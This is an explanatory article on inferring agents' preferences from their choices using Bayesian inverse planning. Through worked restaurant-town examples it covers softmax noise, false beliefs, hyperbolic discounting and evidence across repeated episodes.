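# Inferring an agent's preferences when its beliefs may be false and its choices vary from one episode to the next

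## How preferences are inferred from actions

Inverse planning means inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer starts with a model of how preferences, beliefs and planning habits lead to actions, then uses it to work out which preferences would have made the observed actions sensible. People do this constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, someone who walks past two cafes to eat at a third presumably likes the third best, unless they had never heard of the other two, or meant to stop earlier and forgot.

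An observer can't always infer people's preferences directly from their choices, because people sometimes act against their preferences or on false beliefs. A smoker may light up every day while wishing to quit, and a person may cross town to a restaurant, not knowing that it closed last month.

The idea came from computer science and psychology. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem of recovering a reward function (a score for each situation) from observed optimal behaviour, and characterised all the reward functions that would fit a given behaviour. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people understand one another by solving a similar problem. They expect agents to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently given their beliefs, and use this expectation, called the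 principle of rationality, to work backwards from actions to desires. The agents in the paper's mazes could see everything, however, so their beliefs were always true. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) allowed for both false beliefs and flawed planning. Evans and Stuhlmüller also wrote an online book on these methods with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, whose chapters StampyAI reproduces in a public collection of alignment research. Readers can still run and alter the book's examples in a browser, although according to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org*, a page generated from the project's own files in June 2026, the underlying programming language, WebPPL, is no longer actively maintained.

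### The restaurant town

Evans and colleagues developed their method using a toy model of a town, with a grid of streets, two branches of a donut chain, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Each episode is one trip to lunch, in which an agent leaves a fixed starting point, moves one square at a time, and stops when it enters a restaurant.

The online book gives the town map as code, so readers can count the steps to each shop. The nearer donut shop, D1, is 4 steps from the start. The other branch, D2, and the noodle shop are each 5 steps away. The cafe is 7 steps away by the direct street, which runs right past D2, or 9 steps by an eastern route that avoids D2 but passes the noodle shop.

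Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. In one of the book's sample settings, the cafe has utility 3, the noodle shop 2 and each donut shop (D1 and D2) 1, and each step of walking subtracts 0.1. Lunch at the cafe therefore has a total utility of 2.3 (3 minus 0.7) by the direct street and 2.1 by the eastern route. The total is 1.5 for the noodle shop, 0.6 for D1 and 0.5 for D2. An agent who always chose the best option would take the direct street to the cafe every day.

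### From utilities to actions

Real people do not always take the best option, and an observer who assumed that they did would be stuck the moment someone slipped. Nearly all work in this area therefore uses softmax choice, a rule by which better actions are more probable but not certain:

P(action) ∝ exp(alpha × expected utility of the action)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each available action by the sum over all available actions gives probabilities that add up to 1. The parameter alpha controls how random the agent's choices are. At alpha = 0 the agent picks at random, and as alpha grows it comes closer to picking the best action every time.

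Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. In an example from the online book, a diner named Tom assigns a utility of −10 to a bad meal, 6 to a good one and 8 to a spectacular one. An Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so its expected utility is 3.2. A French restaurant serves them with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, so its expected utility is 5.3. With alpha at 1, Tom chooses the French restaurant with probability 0.89. He still chooses the Italian one about one time in nine, so an observer should infer little from a single visit there.

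On a walk the agent must look further ahead than Tom does. The expected utility of a step is the utility of that step plus the expected utility of whatever the agent thinks it will do next:

EU(step) = U(step) + average of EU(next step)

The definition is recursive, and the computation ends when the agent reaches a restaurant or runs out of time. The definition also includes the agent's prediction of its later choices. This prediction causes no problems if the agent's preferences are stable, but an agent that mispredicts its later choices will plan badly even if nothing is wrong with its utilities.

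Under softmax noise, an agent often makes mistakes that lose little utility and rarely makes ones that lose a lot. At the fork where the eastern route leaves the direct street, going east loses the agent only 0.2 with the sample utilities. At alpha = 1, and taking the later steps as settled, the odds against the detour are about 1.2 to 1, so an observer would learn almost nothing from seeing it. At alpha = 100, the value in the book's code for this town, the odds are close to 500 million to 1. It is therefore hard to explain by noise alone why an agent who reliably walks to good restaurants would take the long way round.

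### From actions back to utilities

To invert the model, the observer needs a set of hypotheses about the agent. An agent type is one complete hypothesis: utilities, beliefs, way of planning and amount of noise. (Evans and colleagues use the word "type" more narrowly, for the way of planning alone.) The prior is the observer's probability for each agent type before seeing any action. The likelihood is the probability that an agent of that type would have acted as the observed agent did, and softmax choice supplies it. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the observer's probability for each agent type afterwards:

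P(agent type | actions) ∝ P(actions | agent type) × P(agent type)

Suppose a cafe and a donut shop stand side by side, so walking distance does not affect the choice, and the observer considers two agent types, each with alpha = 1. The cafe-lover assigns utility 3 to the cafe and 1 to the donut shop, and the donut-lover does the reverse. The agent enters the cafe. A cafe-lover does this with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), which is 0.88, and a donut-lover with probability 0.12. If the observer initially thought the two types equally likely, the posterior probability that the agent is a cafe-lover is 0.88. If the observer had good reason to think donut-lovers were four times as common, the same choice raises that probability from 0.20 to only 0.65.

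In practice the observer does not know alpha either. Let each agent type come in two versions, one with alpha = 1 and one that chooses at random:

| Agent type | Prior | Likelihood of choosing the cafe | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cafe-lover, alpha = 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Donut-lover, alpha = 1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Cafe-lover, alpha = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Donut-lover, alpha = 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

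The two versions of the agent that prefer the cafe now have a combined probability of 0.69, well below 0.88, because uncertainty about the noise has weakened the conclusion about preferences. The observer has also learned nothing about the noise, since the two versions with alpha = 1 still have a combined probability of exactly 0.5. The observer can learn about the noise only by comparing one choice with another.

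### What the agent believes

So far the agent has known the town. To let it be ignorant or mistaken, Evans and colleagues give it a belief, in the form of a probability distribution over possible states of the world. One state might have D1 open and another have it closed. When the agent sees something, it revises this belief by Bayes' rule as well:

P(state | observation) ∝ P(observation | state) × P(state)

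Suppose the agent thinks shop D1 is equally likely to be open or closed, then sees a light in its window from the corner. An open shop has its lights on 90 per cent of the time and a closed one 20 per cent. The agent's probability that D1 is open rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

The agent again chooses by softmax, but now averages utility over its belief as well as over the action's possible outcomes. If donuts at D1 are worth 3 and a closed door 0, the trip to D1 is worth 1.5 before the agent sees the light and 2.45 after. If an alternative worth 2 is close by, seeing the light changes where the agent is most likely to eat, even though its preferences have not changed. Because the choice depends on the agent's belief, an agent that is confident a closed shop is open is as likely to walk to it as if it were open.

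The agent has probabilities about the town, and the observer has separate probabilities about the agent, including what it believes. Each agent type fixes an initial belief, and later beliefs follow from that and from what the agent saw along the way, so the observer doesn't have to guess a new belief for every step of the walk. The online book uses this to write the likelihood of a whole walk as a product of softmax probabilities, one per step, each computed from the belief the agent would have held at that moment. The method requires the observer to know what the agent could see.

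### Preferences that shift as a temptation comes near

False beliefs and noise together explain much odd behaviour, but they do not explain the behaviour of Fred, a smoker described in the online book. Fred knows the health risks, has learned from experience what quitting feels like and still wants to quit, yet he smokes every day. No false belief about the world obviously explains this. Random error does not explain it either, because Fred's lapses are perfectly predictable. An observer who could explain Fred's lapses only as noise would have to conclude that he prefers smoking to having quit, which may well be wrong.

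The best-known formal account of such behaviour is hyperbolic discounting. The agent multiplies the utility of an outcome that lies d time steps away by

1 / (1 + k × d)

where k is the discount rate. The curve drops steeply at first and then flattens out. Evans and colleagues illustrate it with money: the agent takes 100 dollars now over 110 dollars tomorrow, but prefers 110 dollars after 31 days to 100 dollars after 30. With k = 1 per day, the distant 100 dollars are worth 3.23 and the distant 110 dollars 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum. When day 30 arrives, the choice is between 100 now and 110 divided by 2, or 55, and the agent takes the 100. A little algebra locates the switch. The two offers tie when the smaller one is exactly nine days off. With longer to go the agent favours waiting, and with less it favours the quick money.

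Discounting alone does not cause the reversal, because an exponential discounter, who multiplies by the same factor for every further day, never reverses its preference. In the online book's example, with a factor of 0.95 per day, the two distant offers are worth about 21 and 22 dollars, and on day 30 they are worth 100 and 105. Their ratio is the same, so the agent waits both times. The book reports that most real people prefer the 110 dollars when both offers are far off, and that a significant proportion reverse when the day comes, but it gives no figures.

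### Alice and Beth

A hyperbolic discounter's plan for a walk depends on whether it predicts that its preferences will reverse. Evans and colleagues distinguish a Naive planner, which assumes that its future self will weigh things as it does now, from a Sophisticated planner, which predicts its future self correctly. In their example, two walkers have similar preferences, and both rate the cafe above donuts overall.

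Alice, who is Naive, takes the direct street towards the cafe but stops at the donut shop D2 and eats donuts. On any ordinary account her route is a poor choice, because she should have kept going if she wanted the cafe, and D1 was closer if she wanted donuts. Beth, who is Sophisticated, foresees that she would stop at D2 too, so she takes the longer eastern route and reaches the cafe.

The same set of numbers can produce both walks. Evans and colleagues give each restaurant two utilities, one on arrival and one a step later, so a meal can be tempting now and good or bad afterwards. For example, donuts might give 10 on arrival and nothing later, while the cafe gives nothing on arrival and 24 one step later. With k = 1, and ignoring noise, the noodle shop and the small penalty for walking, the discounted values are as follows.

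| Where the walker stands | Nearest donuts | Cafe by the direct street | Cafe by the eastern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 (D1) | 2.67 | 2.18 |
| Fork | 2.50 (D2) | 3.43 | 2.67 |
| Beside D2 | 5.00 (D2) | 4.80 | – |

At the start, Alice values the cafe at 2.67 and the alternative at 2.00, so she heads for the cafe. She predicts what she will do beside D2 using her current valuations, with D2 five steps away and the cafe's payoff eight steps away. From that distance, she values the donuts at 1.67 and the cafe at 2.67, so she expects to walk past D2. When she reaches D2, she values the donuts at 5.00 and the cafe at 4.80, so she goes in.

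Beth does the calculation in the bottom row before she leaves. She cannot get the 2.67 for the direct street, because she would never get past D2. Her real options are D1 at 2.00, D2 at 1.67 and the cafe by the eastern route at 2.18, so she chooses the cafe. At the fork she still prefers it, by 2.67 to 2.50, so she keeps to her plan. If the eastern route did not exist, she would go straight to D1, unless she valued the cafe so highly that she could count on herself to resist D2.

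In the formal model, the Naive and Sophisticated planners differ only in the delay they use to forecast later choices. The Naive planner uses the time between the present and the later choice. The Sophisticated planner resets the delay to zero, because the future self will be choosing in its own present. Both planners use a delay of zero when they act.

### The whole agent, and what one walk reveals

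With these parts in place, an agent in the model of Evans and colleagues consists of five things:

- an initial belief, that is, a probability for each possible state of the town;
- a utility for each outcome;
- a way of planning, which is one of no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated;
- a discount rate k;
- a noise parameter alpha.

The observer infers all five unknowns jointly. For the prior, Evans and colleagues treat the five as independent and spread the probability evenly over a bounded range for each. They divide the continuous quantities into a grid of values, and a computer scores every combination by how probable it makes the observed steps. The online book adds a limit on how many steps ahead the agent looks, and any other quirk of planning could be added if someone can write it as a procedure for choosing.

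Suppose an observer of Alice's walk knows that she is well informed about the restaurants and that D1 and D2 are identical. Evans and colleagues found that joint inference with their model then left two explanations: either Alice's choices are very noisy, or she is a Naive planner. If she is Naive, the walk also limits her utilities to a fairly narrow range. She must value the cafe more than donuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not too much more, or she would have walked past D2. If donuts are worth 10 and k is 1, as above, the cafe must be worth between 18 and 25. The observer therefore has good reason to think that Alice prefers the cafe, even though she ate donuts.

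On the same assumptions, Beth's route makes sense only if the cafe's utility is between 22.5 and 25. Below that range she would settle for D1, and above it she could trust herself to take the direct street without giving in to temptation. Evans and colleagues report the same pattern in their posterior, where the best explanations of her detour pair a higher utility for the cafe with a higher discount rate. An explanation that works only for a narrow range of values gets less probability than one that works for a wide range, so other explanations can compete. For example, Beth's detour passes the noodle shop, and if the shop is closed, she may have been heading there, not knowing it was closed.

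## When the agent is wrong about the world

For its first four steps, Beth's long way to the cafe is also the way to the noodle shop. Evans and colleagues use this overlap in their second example. They keep Beth's path, close the noodle shop, and drop the assumption that the agent knows which restaurants are open. Three explanations then compete:

- the agent wanted noodles and thought the shop was open;
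- the agent is a Sophisticated planner who wanted the cafe and was keeping away from the donut shop;
- the agent chose its steps more or less at random.

What we infer about the agent's preferences depends on which explanation we accept. If the agent was avoiding donuts, the cafe is its favourite, but if it came for noodles, the cafe is at best its second choice. If it was wandering, we learn very little from its choice of lunch.

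The noodle explanation requires both a belief and a preference. In the posterior that Evans and colleagues computed, a strong belief that the shop is open explains the walk best if the agent also values noodles highly, since otherwise it would have no reason to go there. The agent must also prefer the cafe to the donut shop D2 as a fallback, because from the corner by the noodle shop, the cafe is five steps further on and D2 is five steps back.

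Evans and colleagues compared explanations by calculating how probable the walk is for agents with a given property, averaging over everything else about them. They counted an agent as falsely believing the noodle shop was open if it gave that a probability above 0.85. False belief scored higher than avoiding temptation, which, as before, explains the walk only for a narrow range of utilities. These scores measure only how well each property fits the walk, so an observer who knew that many people in the town were dieting could still reasonably favour avoiding temptation as the explanation.

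### A worked example

A smaller case, with invented numbers, shows how the inference works. Two roads lead to the cafe. The short road is direct, and the long road passes the noodle shop but reduces the agent's utility by 1 because of the extra walking. A noodle-lover values noodles at 3 and the cafe at 1, and a cafe-lover does the reverse. Each comes in two versions, one that believes the noodle shop is open with probability 0.9 and one that believes it with probability 0.1. Alpha is 2, and the observer initially considers the four agent types equally likely. To keep the arithmetic short, softmax noise affects only the choice of road. An agent at the noodle shop's door always chooses the available meal it values more.

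A noodle-lover who gives probability 0.9 to the shop being open expects the long road to be worth

0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 − 1 = 1.8

because it can still go on to the cafe if the shop turns out to be closed. The short road is worth 1. With alpha at 2, this agent takes the long road with probability 0.83. If its probability for "open" is only 0.1, the long road is worth 0.2 and the chance of taking it falls to 0.17. A cafe-lover would walk past the noodle shop whether or not it was open. For a cafe-lover the long road is therefore worth 2 and the short road 3, and it takes the long one with probability 0.12, whatever it believes.

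The observer, who knows the noodle shop is closed, sees the agent take the long road, pass the shop and eat at the cafe.

| Agent type | Prior | Likelihood of the long road | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle-lover, thinks "open" 0.9 likely | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Noodle-lover, thinks "open" 0.1 likely | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Cafe-lover, thinks "open" 0.9 likely | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Cafe-lover, thinks "open" 0.1 likely | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

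Although the agent ate at the cafe, the observer is now fairly confident that it prefers noodles. The probability that the agent is a noodle-lover has risen from 0.5 to 0.81, and the probability that it thought the shop was probably open has risen from 0.5 to 0.77.

With the noodle shop closed, everyone who takes the long road ends up at the cafe, so the only evidence of the agent's preferences is its choice of road. Someone who recorded only where the agent ate would get its preferences backwards.

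The observer can add the other two explanations as further agent types. If the observer gives a prior probability of 0.1 to an agent that picks a road at random and is equally likely to prefer either meal, the four original types share the remaining 0.9. The posterior probability that the agent prefers noodles then drops from 0.81 to 0.76.

Temptation is a stronger competing explanation. Suppose there is a donut shop on the short road, and the possible types now include a cafe-lover who knows it would give in there. Before setting out, this agent values a donut lunch at 1, so it is choosing between donuts at 1 and the cafe by the long road at 2. It takes the long road with probability 0.88, slightly more often than the noodle-lover who expects to find the noodle shop open. With equal priors on all five types, the posterior probability of a noodle-lover is only 0.47. It is 0.70 if the tempted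 cafe-lover has a prior of 0.05, so the result depends heavily on that prior.

### Belief and preference are coupled

An observer who learned what the agent believed could infer nothing about its tastes before the walk, but could infer a good deal afterward. In the original four-type example, learning that the agent had thought the shop was probably open would raise the observer's probability that the agent is a noodle-lover from 0.81 to 0.875. Learning that the agent had thought the shop was probably closed would lower that probability from 0.81 to 0.585.

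The inferred belief also depends on the agent's preference. Among noodle-lovers, the posterior probability of the "open" belief is 0.83. Among cafe-lovers it is still 0.5, because the noodle shop doesn't affect which road they choose.

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, call posteriors of this kind coupled, meaning that a conclusion about what the agent believes changes the conclusion about what it wants, and vice versa. Because belief and preference must together explain the same action, they are coupled in the posterior even if the observer's prior treats them as independent, as it does here and in the model of Evans and colleagues. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same structure for language models' decisions. Preferences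 and behavioural traits are independent in the prior, and the observer estimates them jointly from the choices.

A formula shows where the coupling comes from. Let b be the agent's probability that the shop is open, N the utility of noodles and C the utility of the cafe. For an agent that prefers noodles, the advantage of the long road over the short one is

b × (N − C) − 1

For an agent that prefers the cafe, it is −1. The strength of the preference, N − C, is multiplied by b before it affects the choice. If b is zero, the preference for noodles has no effect, and agents that prefer noodles act the same way as agents that prefer the cafe. The next table gives the result for several values of b, with the other numbers unchanged.

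| Agent's probability that the shop is open | Noodle-lover takes the long road | Cafe-lover takes the long road | Posterior for noodle-lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.585 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.807 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.881 |

Evans and colleagues report the same pattern in their larger model. When the agent does not believe the shop is open, the utility of noodles does not affect how plausible the detour is, so the observer can learn nothing about that utility from the detour.

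The product also means that agents with different beliefs and preferences can be indistinguishable. An agent with b = 0.9 that values noodles 2 more than the cafe gets an expected 1.8 from the chance of noodles, and so does an agent with b = 0.45 that values them 4 more. Both take the long road with the same probability. Further observations may or may not tell them apart.

### Observers who assume the agent knows the truth

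Many simpler methods of inverse planning assume that the agent's beliefs are true. In the example, an observer using such a method assumes the agent knew the shop was closed and sets b to zero. Noodle-lovers and cafe-lovers then both have a 0.12 probability of taking the long road, so the posterior stays at 0.5. The observer learns nothing about the agent's tastes from a walk that should have been quite informative.

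Because this observer leaves out false beliefs, they may also mistake a sensible agent for an erratic one. Suppose they started by thinking it equally likely that the agent had alpha = 2 or chose at random. A random agent takes the long road half the time, so after seeing the agent take it, the observer assigns probability 0.81 to random choice. An observer who allowed for both beliefs about the shop would assign only 0.62.

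Three-year-olds may reason in this restricted way. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, discuss the hypothesis that children of this age understand others partly in terms of what they want but cannot represent them as believing something false. If that is right, a three-year-old who watched the detour could not attribute it to a false belief, the explanation most adults would find natural.

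*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) had already extended inverse planning to let an observer infer beliefs and desires jointly. Baker and colleagues (2017) developed the idea with a story much like the noodle shop. A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. There are three trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, but only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

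Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best, Korean next and Lebanese least, and that he probably expected the Mexican truck to be round the corner. The model produces the same inferences, even though the Mexican truck never appears in the scene. His walk is more revealing than the noodle detour because he has to turn back, so the extra distance serves no purpose except checking the far spot. The person passing the noodle shop doesn't have to turn back, because the road continues to the cafe.

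To test how much modeling beliefs contributed, Baker and colleagues built a version of their model, called TrueBelief, in which the agent always knows where the trucks are. For desires, the correlation with people's ratings of the same scenes was 0.91 for the full model and 0.72 for TrueBelief. For beliefs, the correlations were 0.78 and −0.02. TrueBelief probably did as well as it did on desires because in some scenes the agent walks to a truck it can see, so no false belief is involved. The comparison shows that people allow for false beliefs when they infer what someone wants, but not that their inferences are correct, because the agents were animations with no preferences to check against.

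In the noodle example, the observer also needs to know that the shop was closed, which the agent may not know. Suppose the observer sees only the path and thinks the shop was equally likely to be open or closed, whatever the agent believed. In this simplified town, a noodle-lover would never have walked past an open noodle shop, so either the shop was closed or the agent is a cafe-lover. The probability that the agent is a noodle-lover rises only to 0.68, but the observer also learns about the shop from the agent's path, and the probability that it was closed rises from 0.5 to 0.84. Baker and colleagues used the same logic in a second experiment, in which observers couldn't see the food carts, some of which might be closed, and had to infer which of 24 possible arrangements was the real one from the agent's path.

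### Open shops that the agent does not know about

In the opposite error, which is at least as common, the shop is open but the agent thinks it is closed or has never heard of it. The observer sees that the agent doesn't visit and has to decide whether that shows dislike.

In the example with two roads, suppose the noodle shop is open and the agent takes the short road to the cafe. Noodle-lovers do this with probability 0.17 if they think the shop is probably open and 0.83 if they think it is probably closed. Cafe-lovers do it with probability 0.88. The probability that the agent is a noodle-lover falls from 0.5 to 0.36, a much smaller shift than the rise to 0.81 after a long walk. Taking the short road is weaker evidence because most of these agents would take it.

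That average combines two very different results. Staying away lowers the probability that the agent loves noodles to 0.16 if it thought the shop was probably open, but leaves the probability almost unchanged, at 0.49, if it thought the shop was probably closed. An observer who assumes the agent knew the shop was open would put the probability at 0.12 and be close to certain that the agent dislikes noodles, when it may simply not know where to get them.

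Evans and colleagues face this problem in Alice's walk when they allow the two donut shops to differ. Alice passes D1, the nearer branch, and eats at D2. She may be a Naive planner who was tempted by D2 on her way to the cafe. She could also prefer D2's donuts, or not know that D1 is open, which the model represents as her assigning a probability below 0.15 to its being open. Again, false belief and preference scored higher than Naive planning, and people who explained the same walk favoured the same explanations as the model.

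Representing ignorance as a low probability treats someone who thinks D1 is closed the same as someone who has never heard of D1. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) distinguishes these cases, using the example of a person called Sam and a bag of popcorn. Sam has a false belief about the bag if she acts as though it holds chocolate. But if she has never come across the bag or been told about it, she has no belief about its contents, and an observer should not attribute one to her.

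An observer can infer less from a missing visit if the person has never heard of the noodle shop. A person who gives probability 0.1 to the shop being open would still find the long road worthwhile if they valued noodles more than 10 above the cafe, because the expected gain would be more than 0.1 × 10 = 1, the value lost by walking farther. If they stay away, they probably do not like noodles that much. A person who has never heard of the shop would stay away however much they loved noodles, so their absence puts no limit on how strong that preference could be.

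People also pass up options they know about but have never tried. In StampyAI's copy of the online book, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. One always gives chocolate, and the other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. The agent puts the chance of champagne at 0.3, and champagne is worth 20. The observer sees the agent choose chocolate first and wants to know how much it likes chocolate.

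The answer depends on how many choices remain. Trying the unknown option once settles what it gives, and if it turns out to be champagne the agent can have it every time after that. If there are n choices in total, p is the agent's probability of champagne and noise is negligible, a far-sighted agent should try the unknown option first unless chocolate is worth more than

20 × p × n / (p × n + 1 − p)

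With p = 0.3, the threshold is 9.2 for two choices and 15.9 for nine. More choices give the agent longer to enjoy a discovery, so it must like chocolate more to refuse to look for one. In the book's simulations, an observer who assumes optimal planning likewise infers a higher utility for chocolate as the number of choices grows.

That conclusion depends on the observer using the right value of p. If the agent puts the chance of champagne at 0.05, then even with nine choices its refusal shows only that chocolate is worth more than 6.4. An observer who wrongly used 0.3 would more than double that lower limit. The book also suggests that the agent may instead refuse because it looks only a step or two ahead and so misses the value of finding out. A diner who orders the same dish every time might love the dish, expect the others to be bad, or not consider that trying another could improve later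 dinners.

### Where the observer's guesses about beliefs come from

All these results depend on the observer's prior over beliefs. Evans and colleagues use a uniform prior, as does the worked example. That is reasonable when the observer knows nothing about the agent's situation, but usually the observer knows something, and that knowledge can change the results considerably.

If the noodle shop closed this morning without notice, so that nine in ten people would still think it probably open, seeing an agent take the long road raises the probability that the agent loves noodles to 0.87. If the shop closed long ago and only one in five would still think it probably open, the same observation raises that probability to 0.72. In this second case, the probability that the agent held the mistaken belief rises from 0.2 to 0.45. Although that belief makes the detour much easier to explain, it is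 still slightly more likely than not that the agent knew better.

The prior matters even more in the opposite case, where the shop is open and the agent does not go. If nine out of ten people think the shop is open, taking the short road lowers the probability that the agent loves noodles to 0.21. If only one in ten thinks so, the probability falls only to 0.47. Not visiting a restaurant is therefore fair evidence about someone's tastes if the restaurant is famous, but hardly any if it opened yesterday.

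The most direct guide to an agent's beliefs is what it could see. Baker and colleagues calculate the region visible from each position, with walls blocking the view, and the agent updates its beliefs only on what is inside this region. In the noodle shop example, the relevant belief is the one the agent held at the fork, before it reached the door. If a large "closed" sign was in plain view from the fork, the agent can't have taken the long road because it expected noodles, assuming that it noticed the sign.

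*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) turns the agent's first view into a list of candidate beliefs. The observer keeps only the states of the world that are consistent with the initial observation, then considers every way of distributing a fixed number of equal units of probability among them. With four units and two possible states, open and closed, the probability of "open" can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives five candidate beliefs. The observer then computes an exact joint posterior over goals, beliefs and states. The list grows quickly with the number of states. Four shops that may each be open or closed make 16 states, and four units can be spread over them in 3,876 ways, so excluding states at the start saves a great deal of calculation.

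The true state of the world is evidence about what an agent believes, because people are right about their surroundings more often than chance. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) includes this in the prior as the probability of an initial belief given the actual initial state. With this term, an observer can assume that most people know about a closure while leaving some probability for those who do not. If the observer assumes that beliefs always match reality, a simplification the paper uses, the problem reduces to inferring the goal and the state. That is safe when the agent can see everything, but in the noodle example the observer would again learn nothing.

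What the agent has been told can override what it could see. In *The Theory of Mind Utility*, the observer keeps a record of what Sam has encountered and what others have told her, and checks any proposed belief against it. If someone she trusts has told her that the bag holds popcorn, the observer can attribute a true belief to her. Similarly, if an observer heard a friend tell the agent that the noodle shop had closed, the observer should consider it much less likely that the agent mistakenly believes the shop is open.

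An agent's words are also evidence of its beliefs. *BASIS* (2026) considers people who ask an AI system for help while mistaken about their situation, so that following the request literally would not get them what they want. It bases the prior over a person's beliefs on what they have observed and what they asked for. For example, a person who asks the way to a noodle shop evidently knows that it exists and probably thinks it is open. *BASIS* describes this inference only conceptually and does not compute a posterior.

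Past visits are the hardest clue to use because they bear on both belief and preference. A person who ate at the noodle shop last week knows where it is and has reason to expect it to be open. They also chose to go there, so they probably like it. People tend to keep track of places they care about, so noodle-lovers are more likely than cafe-lovers to have heard about the closure. The model of Evans and colleagues uses a prior that treats belief and preference as independent, so in the worked example it overstates how strongly the detour supports a preference for noodles. If only one noodle-lover in five still thinks the shop is open, the posterior for noodles falls from 0.81 to 0.72, whatever the cafe-lovers believe.

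## How each further episode changes the inference

One walk usually leaves several explanations standing. A second walk by the same agent helps because each explanation must now account for both. If the agent type stays the same, and if the episodes are independent given the type, the likelihoods multiply:

P(agent type | episodes 1 to n) ∝ P(agent type) × P(episode 1 | agent type) × … × P(episode n | agent type)

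Independence here means that an observer who already knows the agent's type learns nothing about Tuesday's lunch from Monday's. Without knowing the type, the observer can learn a good deal, because Monday's lunch is evidence about the type.

The observer can also take the episodes one at a time, using each posterior as the prior for the next. The result is the same as when all the episodes are taken together, and under these assumptions their order makes no difference. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Theory of Mind Across Time* (Zhang, Wu and Jokinen, 2024) uses this method in its model of how people infer a preference from several observations.

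The observer in the first example, who saw the agent choose a cafe over the donut shop next door, considered a cafe-lover and a donut-lover, each in a version with alpha = 1 and a version that chooses at random. One visit raised the probability that the agent prefers the cafe to 0.69 and left the probability of random choice at 0.50. If the agent goes to the cafe again, these become 0.80 and 0.39. If it has donuts the second time, they become 0.50 and 0.70. A repeated choice is therefore evidence about how steadily the agent chooses as well as what it prefers. A mixed record makes this observer suspect noise, because the types it considers allow no other explanation.

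### What persists and what varies

Multiplying likelihoods makes sense only if something about the agent carries over from one episode to the next, and this is usually assumed to be its utilities. In slides on their paper, Evans and colleagues call utility the "enduring cause" of behaviour, as opposed to its "contingent effects". If someone moves to another town, a list of the turns they used to take on the way to lunch no longer helps predict what they will do, but their liking for noodles still does. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from self-driving cars, where engineers infer cost functions from expert drivers and use them to guide vehicles through surroundings that the experts never drove in.

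An agent's way of planning and its memory limits can also persist across episodes. *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) treats memory capacity as a fixed trait of simulated agents in a navigation task and recovers it from fewer than 100 steps.

An agent's beliefs change, but often for reasons the observer can follow. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) models an agent that keeps a single goal while its belief changes from step to step with what it has seen.

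Moods and appetites are harder, because they change for reasons the observer rarely sees. Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, argue that a model should specify an agent's preferences as random rather than fixed. A hierarchical model is one way to do this. It has an upper layer of lasting traits, such as how much the agent likes noodles on average and how much that liking varies, and a lower layer with the liking on one particular day. To find the likelihood of an episode, the observer averages over the moods the agent might have been in:

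P(episode | lasting traits) = sum over moods of P(mood | lasting traits) × P(episode | mood, lasting traits)

The observer then multiplies across episodes as before.

If moods vary, each episode is weaker evidence about lasting taste. Suppose the noodle shop and the cafe stand side by side, both open, and the agent values the meal it wants at 2 units more than the other, with alpha = 2. If tastes are fixed, one noodle lunch raises the probability that the agent is a noodle-lover from 0.50 to 0.98. If instead noodle-lovers want noodles on four days out of five and cafe-lovers on one day out of five, one noodle lunch raises the probability only to 0.79, and it takes three in a row to reach 0.98.

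Moods and softmax noise both make choices vary, but noise affects each step separately, while a mood lasts for the whole episode. A noisy agent may turn the wrong way and come back, whereas an agent in the mood for the cafe today walks there as directly as one that always prefers it. An observer can often tell the two apart by watching the whole walk, but may be unable to do so from a record of only where the agent eats.

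A taste for variety violates the independence assumption, because eating noodles yesterday makes them less appealing today. The observer can still multiply the probabilities of the episodes, as long as each is conditioned on the agent type and everything that happened before that episode. The order of the episodes then matters, as it also does when the agent learns something in one episode that it can use in the next.

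### Two more days at the noodle shop

On the first day in the noodle shop example, the agent took the long road past the closed shop, and the probability that it was a noodle-lover rose to 0.81. On the second day, it took the short road.

An observer who tracks what the agent has seen knows that the agent found the shop closed. If the agent expects it to stay closed, it has no reason to take the long road. Noodle-lovers and cafe-lovers then both take the short road with probability 0.88, so the posterior stays at 0.81.

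By contrast, an observer who treats the agent's belief as fixed assumes that a noodle-lover who thought the shop was probably open on the first day still thinks so, and would probably have gone back. That type takes the short road with probability only 0.17, far less often than the others. The posterior falls to 0.57 because the observer mistakes learning for a lack of interest in noodles.

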